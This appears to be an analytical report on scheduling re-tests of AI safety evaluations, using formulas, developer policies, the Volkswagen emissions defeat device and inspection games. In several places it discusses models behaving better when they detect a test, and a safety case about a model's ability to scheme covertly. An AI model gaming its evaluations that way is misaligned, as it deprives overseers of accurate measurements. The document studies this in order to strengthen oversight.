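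longest safe interval = D × log2(M) − response time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's *50% time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

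Suppose a developer sets the alarm at a time horizon of 10 hours and believes that harm becomes possible at 40 hours. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the two doublings from 10 to 40 hours take 7.2 months. If the developer needs two months to respond, it has to repeat the test within 5.2 months.

The table gives the longest safe interval in months for other margins and doubling times, still with two months to respond.

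| Margin | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5.0 | 1.6 | none |
| Fourfold | 12.0 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| Eightfold | 19.0 | 8.8 | 3.7 |

METR (2026) reports that the doubling time in the original dataset was roughly seven months for 2019 to 2025. A fourfold margin would have been enough for yearly testing at that pace, but a developer that tests once a year at the current pace needs a margin of nearly fifteenfold.

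The last column is a hypothetical case in which progress speeds up by another factor of 1.9. METR estimated an acceleration of that size in Anthropic's scores on a different benchmark measure since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). With a twofold margin, no interval between tests would then be short enough, because the model could reach the harmful level before the developer had finished responding. The developer would have to set the alarm lower or prepare its response in advance.

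Outsiders may find it hard to check the doubling time inside a company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions.

The response time also has to include the time spent testing. A time-horizon evaluation typically takes METR at least one to two weeks, not counting the time needed to decide what to do about the result.

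### What the doubling time leaves out

Time horizon is only a proxy for danger. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear success criteria that a program can check. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons differed, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A fourfold margin on software tasks could therefore mean a much larger or smaller margin on other tasks, such as planning a biological attack.

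Multiplying the time horizon by the same amount does not always add the same difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI barely increased with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a margin covers a range like this, AI systems could cross it much faster than the formula predicts. Leading models passed this range long ago, but there could be others among longer tasks, where there is less data. In January 2026, METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

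The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the calculation, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would put the 5.2-month interval between about 4.5 and 5.9 months. But a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

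An error of that size matters a great deal if the developer estimated the harmful level by a different method, because the error then doesn't affect both levels equally. If a model's true horizon were 2.3 times the measured one, a supposed fourfold margin would be 1.7-fold, and the longest safe interval would be less than four weeks. A developer who wants a safety factor, as in the aircraft method, would do better to apply it to the margin than to the doubling time.

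The test also needs to measure reliably at the alarm level. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using. An alarm set at 30 hours on those tasks could have failed to go off.

METR's trend describes successive new models. A developer can use it to decide how often to test the newest model in training, but a released model's abilities do not double every 3.6 months. For an open-weight model such as gpt-oss, D should be the time attackers take to double what they can get out of the same weights through better tools, prompts or fine-tuning, which METR's trend doesn't measure.

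### Frequent tests and thorough tests

Some faults appear without warning, rather than growing towards a known limit, and stay hidden until someone looks for them. For example, an update can disable a safety filter that users rarely trigger, and an emergency valve can jam years before anyone needs it. For such faults, engineers calculate the *average unavailability*, the share of time that a protective device would not work if needed.

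Suppose faults appear at a constant rate of λ a year, and a routine test every T years can find a proportion c of them, its *coverage*. A fault can appear at any moment between two tests, so on average one that the test can find stays hidden for T/2. The others remain until a full examination, which takes place every L years, so they stay hidden for L/2 on average. If faults are rare and engineers fix them as soon as they find them, then

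average unavailability ≈ cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2

Suppose an AI system's safeguards develop a hidden fault about once in ten years (λ = 0.1). A quarterly test covers 70% of possible faults, and a full audit takes place every three years. The first row of the table shows the result for this case, and each of the other rows changes one assumption.

| Programme | Unavailability | Days a year |
|---|---|---|
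| Quarterly test, 70% coverage, audit every three years | 0.054 | 20 |
| Test twice as often | 0.049 | 18 |
| Raise coverage to 90% | 0.026 | 10 |
| Audit every year | 0.024 | 9 |

Doubling the number of routine tests barely reduces the unavailability, because most of it comes from faults that those tests can't find. Even continuous testing with the same coverage would leave it at 0.045. Adding new kinds of test or doing the full audit sooner would reduce it much more.

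This result depends on the test missing the same faults every time. If the test had an independent 70% chance of catching any fault each time, it would probably catch a fault missed in one quarter in the next. Unavailability would then be about 0.023 without any full audit, and testing twice as often would halve it. A developer therefore needs to know whether the test misses faults at random or misses the same ones repeatedly. It will miss the same ones if the model recognises the test and behaves well each time, or if a checklist leaves something out.

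In Zhang and Esposito's record, reviewers also scored a test version of Zara before its changes went live. Between May and early July, their overall impression of it fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the nine checklist scores barely moved. Running the checklist every day would not have revealed this decline. Zhang and Esposito recommend keeping a question about the overall impression on technical forms.

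Slow repairs can also cancel the benefit of frequent tests. If the developer in the example takes two months to fix each fault that a routine test finds, unavailability rises by about 0.012, more than twice as much as testing twice as often would reduce it.

The formula treats all hidden faults as equally bad and assumes that their rate, λ, is known. Few developers could defend a figure for λ today. But both terms are proportional to λ, so changing it doesn't affect the ranking of the four programmes, and the comparison is useful even when the absolute figures are guesses.

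### Weighing the cost of testing against drift

A firm with a customer-service agent may care less about rare disasters than about gradual changes in quality. Zhang and Esposito derive an interval for such cases by treating reliability as a quantity that drifts at random. If q is the variance that drift adds each week, then h weeks after a precise test the variance has grown to qh, and its average over the period is qh/2. Let κ be the weekly loss from each unit of variance, and let c now stand for the cost of a test. The weekly cost that depends on the interval is

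c/h + κqh/2

Short intervals make the first term large, and long intervals the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives −c/h² + κq/2 = 0, so

best interval = √(2c/κq)

Suppose a test costs $2,000, and each week of drift adds $40 to the expected weekly loss (κq = 40). The best interval between tests is √(4,000/40), or 10 weeks, at a total cost of $400 a week. If drift were four times as fast, the best interval would be 5 weeks. Moderate errors in the inputs do little harm because the interval depends on the square root of their ratio. Testing every 20 weeks would raise the total cost from $400 to $500 a week.

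The short formula holds when the test's sampling error is small compared with the drift between tests. It also assumes that losses grow in proportion to the variance, which is reasonable for small changes in the quality of job interviews. The formula is much less suitable for a catastrophe, where κ is enormous and nobody can estimate it well.

Zhang and Esposito did not calculate a best interval for Zara, because they didn't know what a batch of reviews cost or how much unreliability cost the firm. They did estimate how long a result stayed informative. Leaving out the logged changes, the score moved by a standard deviation of about 0.086 in a week, so q is about 0.0074. They asked when the uncertainty would be as large as the change that followed the April update, 0.20 standard deviations. The last batch left a variance of about 0.003, so the answer is

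(0.20² − 0.003) / 0.0074 ≈ 5 weeks

After about five weeks without a test, the firm could no longer have told whether a change as large as its biggest update had occurred. The 95% range runs from 1 to 21 weeks, because a variance estimated from only 14 batches is imprecise. Five weeks is also a kind of average over a few sudden jumps. Once Zhang and Esposito allowed for the late-May jump as well as the logged changes, the remaining scores were consistent with no drift. Another firm should therefore use the same method to calculate its own figure.

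Measurements can drift, which makes repeated tests harder to compare. One of Zara's reviewers gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower than another on the same batches. After this stricter reviewer joined in May, the raw average showed almost no trend, even though the adjusted score rose by about 0.10 standard deviations a month. A firm relying on the raw average would have missed the improvement. Zhang and Esposito recommend having at least two reviewers score part of every batch and treating a new version of an AI judge as a new reviewer.

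Support tickets provided a partial check from outside the review process. Complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical issues, which is consistent with the adjusted scores. But the mix of job applicants also changed, and some groups may be more likely to complain than others.

A repeated test also doesn't help the firm if nobody can act on the result. Zara's reviewers produced findings every fortnight, but the live system changed only three times in five months. Zhang and Esposito take this as a sign that the firm had more findings than it could fix, though it may have preferred to bundle its changes. If it couldn't keep up with repairs, spending money on faster repairs would probably have done more good than spending it on weekly tests.

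### Fixed dates and triggers

Developers can repeat a test on fixed dates or whenever something changes. Srivastava and Sah argue that the schedule should follow the measured rate at which evidence decays, not fixed dates. They suggest that a stable classifier might keep its certification for years, while an agent in a shifting market might need a new one within weeks. As an illustration, they model confidence as decaying exponentially, but note that real decay is often sudden.

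Tests triggered by a change work well when the change is sudden, as long as someone notices it. A developer knows when it has fine-tuned a model, rewritten a prompt or connected a new tool, and can test straight away instead of waiting for the next quarter. Zara's record shows the weakness of relying on triggers alone. A firm that tested only after logged changes to the live system would have had no reason to test between mid-April and 16 July, so it would have missed the late-May jump for six to eight weeks. Fortnightly reviews picked it up in the next batch.

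Zhang and Esposito therefore recommend testing after every logged change, and deciding how often to test in between based on how much the results move without a logged cause. They expect less of this movement when a firm keeps its whole configuration under version control and its supplier offers dated, unchanging versions of the model. Such a firm could safely leave longer gaps between scheduled tests.

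Triggers can also miss a series of small changes. Suppose a developer retests only when a new version's capability score is at least 10% higher than the previous version's. Ten updates of 8% each would never trigger a retest, but together they would more than double the score, using up a twofold margin. The developer can avoid this by comparing each version with the last one that went through the full test.

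Some triggers are outside the developer's control, such as the publication of an easier attack or a sudden influx of a new kind of user. The developer may hear of these late or not at all, so it still needs a deadline for the next test, which it can set with the margin method. In the example with a 3.6-month doubling time, the developer would retest after any significant change and in any case within 5.2 months. Anyone who wants to look good on the day can prepare for a fixed date, which is a reason to add some tests at random times.

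## What re-evaluation schedules do developers and regulators follow?

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary 2023 policy on catastrophic risks, used something close to the margin method. It called for new tests whenever a model's *effective compute* had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. The tests had to leave a buffer, so that a model that passed could grow sixfold in effective compute before reaching the danger level. If a model only just passed and then grew fourfold before the next test, it would still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach that level.

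Anthropic has since dropped both numbers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also moved away from fixed intervals.

### Why the fixed intervals went

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its three-month interval for re-evaluating models with six months of accumulated improvements made after a model's main training. The shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones and better methods, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In its public record of updates to the policy, Anthropic (2026) adds that its last round under the old rule finished three days late because teams were still improving their elicitation, and that some tests still lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several answers.

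This is a good reason for a longer interval, since frequent repetition does little about faults that a test always misses.

The same revision removed the sixfold buffer because Anthropic could not predict with confidence how close a model was to a threshold. In one field, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the buffer and relied on observation and rough predictions instead. By 2025, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed Anthropic to keep its ordinary safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This wording is more honest than a number that couldn't be justified, but outsiders can't check whether a model meets the standard.

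OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), relies on tests during development and before deployment. OpenAI explains there that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. A rule tied to compute could miss such gains.

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In later versions, it promises regular testing but omits those figures. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the policies of 12 developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. They write that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible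 adaptation from a weaker promise unless the developer publishes its changes and the reasons for them.

### What triggers a new evaluation now

Anthropic's policy now sets deadlines for publishing reports rather than for running tests. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months, describing its models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. The information in a report may therefore be seven months old by the time the next one comes out. Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly.

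OpenAI re-evaluates its models mainly when it deploys them. It runs quick evaluations that can keep up with frequent releases and checks them with "periodic deeper dives", but doesn't say how often the deeper dives take place. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its safety framework in August. The company was still using the framework to classify Astra on 1 September.

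OpenAI may be adding a re-evaluation trigger based on training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company was still developing a framework to implement this.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company policies like these have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories fully assess a model before putting it on the market and run lighter tests at points they choose, such as after a given amount of training compute. They also send the EU's AI Office an updated report for their most capable models at least every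 six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if they have reason to think their earlier justification no longer holds.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law.

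| Rules | Elapsed time | Added training | Capability gain | Release or modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk report every 3 to 6 months | No set amount | Analysis within 30 days of finding a significantly riskier internal model | Analysis if the released model is significantly more capable |
| OpenAI | Periodic deeper tests, no interval | Tests during development, no set amount | Updates with unexpectedly large gains | Tests before deployment |
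| DeepMind | Regular tests, no interval | No set amount | Later versions with meaningful new capabilities | First external release |
| EU Code | Updated report every 6 months for the most capable models | Lighter tests at points the developer chooses | Update after a material change | Full assessment before market entry |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Yearly review of the framework | None | None | Published assessment for a new or substantially modified model |

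The American laws make a developer's own schedule binding but don't set one. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. The risk of a fine may give developers a reason to promise less. A company that promised a test every three months and finished one three days late might have broken the law, while a company that promised only to test regularly would almost certainly not have.

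A developer's most extensive commitments may also be outside the binding document. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. The Governance Framework describes the Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

### What an alert threshold assumes

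DeepMind defines *Critical Capability Levels*, at which a model could cause severe harm without further protections, and sets a lower *alert threshold* for each. If a model tests below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that the models it develops before the next regular test will stay below the critical level.

The inference takes three steps:

1. The most capable current model scores below the alert threshold A.
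2. No model developed before the next test will be more than g times as capable.
3. Every such model will therefore score below g × A, which is safe if g × A is no higher than the critical level C.

A safety test measures only a model's current capability. Inferring that the model will remain safe until the next test also requires a forecast of how much its capability will grow and knowledge of the level above which harm becomes possible. If the model's measured capability is half that level, the inference holds as long as capability no more than doubles between tests.

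The forecast has to cover the largest plausible jump, not just the average one. Suppose capability usually grows by half between quarterly tests but more than doubles in one quarter out of twenty. A developer whose best model is just below the alert threshold then has a 5% chance of passing the critical level before the next test. If its models stayed that close to the threshold for two years, the chance of at least one such jump would be about 34%.

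*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that rests on this kind of inference. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, partly because the model did poorly on tests of stealth and situational awareness. The reviewers ask how long such an argument remains valid. Situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth make a product more useful, so DeepMind will be working to strengthen capabilities that its safety argument relies on the model lacking.

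AI developers are trying to improve these capabilities, so they can't assume that growth will be slow, and they should expect the second step to fail sooner than it would for a capability nobody was trying to improve. Bridge owners don't have this problem, because although traffic grows and concrete decays, the road authority isn't trying to speed up the decay.

The reviewers recommend that a safety case specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it. That would help a developer know when to withdraw the case, provided someone observes the behaviour in time.

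### Judging the schedules

To judge a re-evaluation schedule, an outsider needs to know how large the safety margin is, how fast the developer expects capability to grow, and whether the trigger works even if nobody notices a change. The first row below describes the policy that Anthropic gave up.

| Rules | Margin stated? | Assumed growth stated? | Does the trigger depend on noticing the change? |
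|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Yes, sixfold | Yes, at most fourfold between tests | No, the company can count compute |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No | No | Not for regular reports, but yes for extra analyses |
| OpenAI | No | No | Not for releases, but yes for unexpected gains |
| DeepMind | Alert thresholds, but no general size | No | Not for regular tests, but yes for new capabilities in later versions |
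| EU Code | Requires one, but sets no size | Developers estimate when they will reach higher risk tiers | Not for six-monthly updates, but yes for material changes |
| SB 53 and RAISE | No | No | Not for yearly reviews or new models, but partly for modified ones |

The EU Code is the best of the current rules because signatories must consider both the margin and the pace. METR's (2025) template for such frameworks includes a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers. But the Code lets developers choose the numbers, and a six-month interval may be too long for some of the numbers they choose. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 3.2-fold in six months, and it would grow further during any time needed to respond.

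A margin also needs a clear upper end, because its size is indefinite unless someone has defined where unacceptable risk begins. All 12 developers that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, often because their thresholds used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. The scores cover only written commitments, so a developer may use a more precise margin in practice than it publishes. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

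How long a compute buffer lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. Anthropic's current policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year, and it defines a doubled rate of progress as two years' growth in one, or 81-fold. The old sixfold buffer would have lasted 9.8 months at the ninefold rate but only 4.9 months at the doubled rate, which is less than the six months that may now pass between risk reports.

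The old trigger, a fourfold increase in compute, would have adjusted automatically to faster growth. Compute grows fourfold in 7.6 months at the lower rate and 3.8 months at the higher one, so tests would have come twice as often. Tests on a fixed schedule don't speed up this way, though they do catch improvements that need little extra compute.

### When the trigger depends on noticing

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it can be to notice a change in time. The threshold is met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because AI is automating the research. Faster progress also shortens how long any earlier pass remains valid.

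*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces what Anthropic told investors about this threshold in three filings. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on observations of current ones.

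The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, agrees with the August assessment that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2, and Zinner reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

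The difference between 1.97 and the threshold of 2 is probably smaller than the error in the estimate, but it can determine whether external review is compulsory. Anthropic's policy requires external review of risk reports with significant redactions only once the company concludes that its models have crossed the threshold. Review therefore doesn't normally become compulsory until after Anthropic has made that decision, which is the judgement that most needs reviewing. METR reviewed the August section anyway.

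Letting expectations count was a sensible change of emphasis, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. But forecasts are harder to check than measurements. Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects, and METR could not publish the forecasts it saw because Anthropic redacted them.

One definition in OpenAI's framework has a similar delay. A model reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is that the model is a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is that, for several months, it produces each generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. If OpenAI needed three months at that speed to confirm the lagging indicator, 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace would already have occurred.

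A cautious default can make up for some of this delay. On 7 August 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking capability (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). It had reached that conclusion the night before, from evaluations run over the previous few days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at Critical on 1 September, after further tests. If the company had waited for proof, or tested only at release, it would have lost more than three weeks' warning.

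Anthropic adopted a comparable default when it launched Claude Opus 4.5. It was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, so Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In February 2026 it published the report for Opus 4.6, although it had judged that this model did not cross the threshold. Deciding whether a report is due therefore requires comparing two models, which is easier than judging a model's absolute capability.

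### How much flexibility the reasons justify

Developers have good reasons not to fix every detail in advance. Thorough tests take weeks of skilled work, and a rushed test may understate what a model can do. Anthropic also found that specific methods go out of date as research advances. A date set in advance may not match when a model changes.

These reasons support flexibility about how and when to test, but a developer could still publish its current estimates of the margin and the pace of progress, with ranges, and revise them when the evidence changes. If an estimate turned out wrong, outsiders would still be able to see which assumption had failed. The estimates could reveal something about a company's research plans, but broad ranges would give away little.

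Anthropic's chief executive has proposed two measures that would reduce dependence on such estimates. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for laws that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies with employee-like access, and for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, who could notice a change between scheduled reports. A speed limit would cap the growth rate that developers otherwise have to assume. If a developer could not legally advance more than threefold between tests, it could set its alert threshold at a third of the danger level, although someone would still have to measure whether it had kept to the limit.

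## How should re-testing change when someone adapts to it?

Unlike traffic crossing a bridge, people who attack AI systems look for the weakest point, and they share what they find. An *adaptive adversary* is someone who observes a test or defence and changes their behaviour in response. Most of the statistics so far assume that nobody does this. For example, the rule of three's upper limit on the failure rate does not hold against an attacker who learns that a model fails in Welsh and then writes only in Welsh. AI defences that passed fixed tests have failed against attackers who adapted to them.

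The company or model being tested can also adapt. A company that knows the date and content of a test can prepare for it, and a model may behave better when it detects a test.

### Measuring security by effort

A computer system that nobody attacks can go for years without a breach, and those years tell us almost nothing about how hard it would be to break into. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, therefore proposed measuring security by the effort attackers spend instead of by time. Effort includes money, hours, skill and experience. It also includes practice on a different system, and bribes, which take no time at all. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the probability that the system resists an attack of effort e is

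R(e) = P(E > e)

The hazard rate is the chance of a breach in the next small amount of effort, given that the system has resisted so far.

A pass expires sooner when outsiders spend more time attacking the model. Suppose skilled testers spend 500 hours attacking a model without success. If outsiders of similar skill spend 50 hours a month on it after release, they will take ten months to match the testers' effort. If the model becomes popular and they spend 5,000 hours a month, they will take three days.

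A long record of failed attacks also differs from a long record of safe crossings, because each failure can make the next attack more likely to succeed. Suppose one of 1,000 possible passwords is correct, and an attacker tries them without repeating any. The first guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. After 900 failures, the next guess has a 1 in 100 chance. Littlewood and colleagues note that the list of failed guesses is valuable, since the attacker could sell it.

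Usually the owner doesn't know whether there is a way in. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 50% chance that exactly one of 1,000 known attacks works. After 900 of them have failed, the chance that one works is down to 9%, but each of the remaining 100 is nearly twice as likely to succeed as it was at the start (0.09% instead of 0.05%). Those failures are also very weak evidence about attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Littlewood and colleagues expect attackers to abandon methods that have stopped working and invent others, so the mix of inputs never stabilises the way it can in ordinary reliability work.

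Attackers are more effective when they share information. If ten people each try 100 of 1,000 possible passwords at random, without consulting one another, the chance that at least one gets in is 65%. If they divide the list between them, they are certain to get in, and all ten then know the password.

Effort is hard to measure because it combines quantities as different as money and experience. Littlewood and colleagues called their proposal tentative and suggested starting with systems of modest security, where researchers would see enough breaches to study. In *Towards operational measures of computer security*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) used two follow-up experiments to study how to measure attackers' effort and reward. Even a rough count of attack hours would probably be a better guide to when a safeguard needs retesting than the months since the last test.

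### Does easier testing help attackers or defenders?

If a developer gives outsiders more access to a system, honest testers find flaws faster, but so do attackers. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, the security researcher Ross Anderson showed that under ideal conditions the two effects cancel. He starts from a standard model of software testing in which testers find flaws at random and the developer fixes each one immediately. After t hours of testing, the failure rate is about K/t, where K depends on the original quality of the software.

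If the developer restricts access so that every flaw is four times as hard to find, the defenders' 10,000 hours of testing find only what 2,500 hours would have found before. The remaining flaws would cause four times as many failures under open access. But the attackers also work four times as slowly, so they succeed at the same rate as before.

Anderson presents this as a way to find out which real conditions upset the balance. One is that developers don't always fix flaws immediately. For example, IBM used to fix bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported them. Open-weight models are a harder case, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

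The testers' motives matter too. Anderson writes that a vendor's paid evaluators are often much worse at finding flaws than the outsiders who attack the product once it is on sale. A new tester may also quickly find several bugs in software that seemed very reliable after one person had tested it for a long time. A developer that gives the same team the same job every quarter will therefore tend to overestimate its system's security.

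Flaws can also come in clusters. Few people outside the payment industry had paid attention to the processors that protect bank customers' PINs until researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Many more attacks soon followed, and Anderson says they made the technology largely ineffective. The earlier lack of published attacks mostly reflected how little effort anyone had put into finding them.

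Attackers have the greatest advantage when a system has many rare flaws. In Anderson's example, a system has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs to find only one, which takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, but has only a 0.1% chance of having found the one the attacker uses. The defender therefore can't rely on finding flaws one at a time, and does much better if many of them have a common cause that a single change can remove.

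### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A small study led to the discovery of the best-known case of a tested party defeating its test. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars as they were driven on five Californian routes, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third mostly met the standard but emitted about ten times the limit in the hills.

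The two dirtiest cars had passed the laboratory test on rollers, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre against a limit of about 0.043. Cold engines couldn't explain the higher emissions on the road, because the road tests began with warm engines, which should emit less. The researchers had also checked the cars for fault codes and found none. They did not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today (2015), the news service of the university that ran the study, later identified both cars as Volkswagens.

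Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the official notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 vehicles with such software in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

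The laboratory test had no chance of detecting this fault, so running it more often would not have helped. A stricter limit would not have helped much either, since one of the two cars would have passed even if the limit had been halved. On the road, the difference was large enough for a fairly crude measurement to reveal. But the route mattered. On a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres, one of the Volkswagens averaged six times the standard but met it on flat stretches with the cruise control on, so it could have passed a short test on such a stretch.

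On 25 September 2015, a week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it might test any vehicle under conditions that could reasonably occur in normal use, in addition to the standard tests (EPA, 2015). Fortune (2015) reported that this would include driving cars on the road. Critics had called the existing tests predictable (Krisher and Daly, 2015), and Chris Grundler, the official in charge, said of the new ones, "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are" (Cook, 2015).

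The European Union also introduced road tests, but its work on them had begun earlier, with a working group set up in January 2011, according to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016). From September 2017, new diesel models were allowed to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre on the road, and from January 2020 up to 1.5 times, according to the research organisation ICCT (2016). The two Volkswagens emitted at least about 215 milligrams per kilometre on the Californian routes, so they would probably have failed even under the more lenient 2017 limit of 168.

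Grundler told European lawmakers in 2016 that even with road testing, regulators needed to check whether emission controls kept working after years of use (Fortune, 2016).

### How often must an inspector look?

Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. But even a penalty this large won't deter a company that is sure it will pass every test. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, can show how penalties and tests work together.

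An *inspection game* has an inspector with limited resources and an inspected party who may gain by breaking a rule. Much of the early work concerned arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers how to inspect a sample when the other side may tamper with the items to make a violation harder to find. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats the general problem as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing in which the inspected party, rather than nature, determines whether the hypothesis is true.

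Suppose a violator gains g if the inspector misses the violation and loses L if the inspector catches it. The inspector looks with probability p, and each inspection detects a violation with probability d. The violator's average return is

(1 − pd)g − pdL

This is zero or less, so that breaking the rule doesn't pay, when

pd ≥ g / (g + L)

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, the right-hand side is 0.2. The table shows how often the inspector then has to look.

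| Detection probability | Inspection probability needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 25% | 80% |
| Below 20% | No frequency is enough |

If the loss were 99 instead of 4, pd would need to be only 0.01. Heavy penalties can therefore make up for rare inspections or weak tests, but not for a test that never detects the violation.

In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) derives an equivalent condition for arms control and applies similar reasoning to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. Inspectors there should check each passenger with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, so with a €3 ticket and a €60 fine they should check one passenger in 20. Avenhaus notes that regular fare dodgers often recognise the inspectors before being checked. This lowers d, much as evaluation awareness does in a test of an AI model.

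False alarms mean that deterrence requires more frequent inspections, because they also punish people who follow the rules. Suppose the test detects half of all violations but wrongly accuses an honest party 20% of the time, with the same loss of 4. An honest party then loses an average of 0.8 per inspection, and the inspection probability needed for deterrence rises from 40% to 59%.

The inspected party may also learn from seeing an inspection. Suppose an inspector can visit a company once a year, and a visit catches only violations in the same quarter. After the visit, the company can safely break the rules until the year ends. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives the inspector's best strategy for games of this kind. If the company gains 1 from an uncaught violation, loses 4 if caught, and can violate at most once a year, the inspector should visit in each of the first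 three quarters with probability 1/8 and in the last with probability 5/8. The company can still expect to gain 3/8, for example by breaking the rules only after the visit.

The inspector can do better by dropping the quota and visiting at random, with a 20% chance each quarter regardless of past visits. The expected gain from a violation is then zero in every quarter, and the inspector makes only 0.8 visits a year on average. However, about 41% of years will pass without a visit, which an inspector may struggle to defend when their budget is under review.

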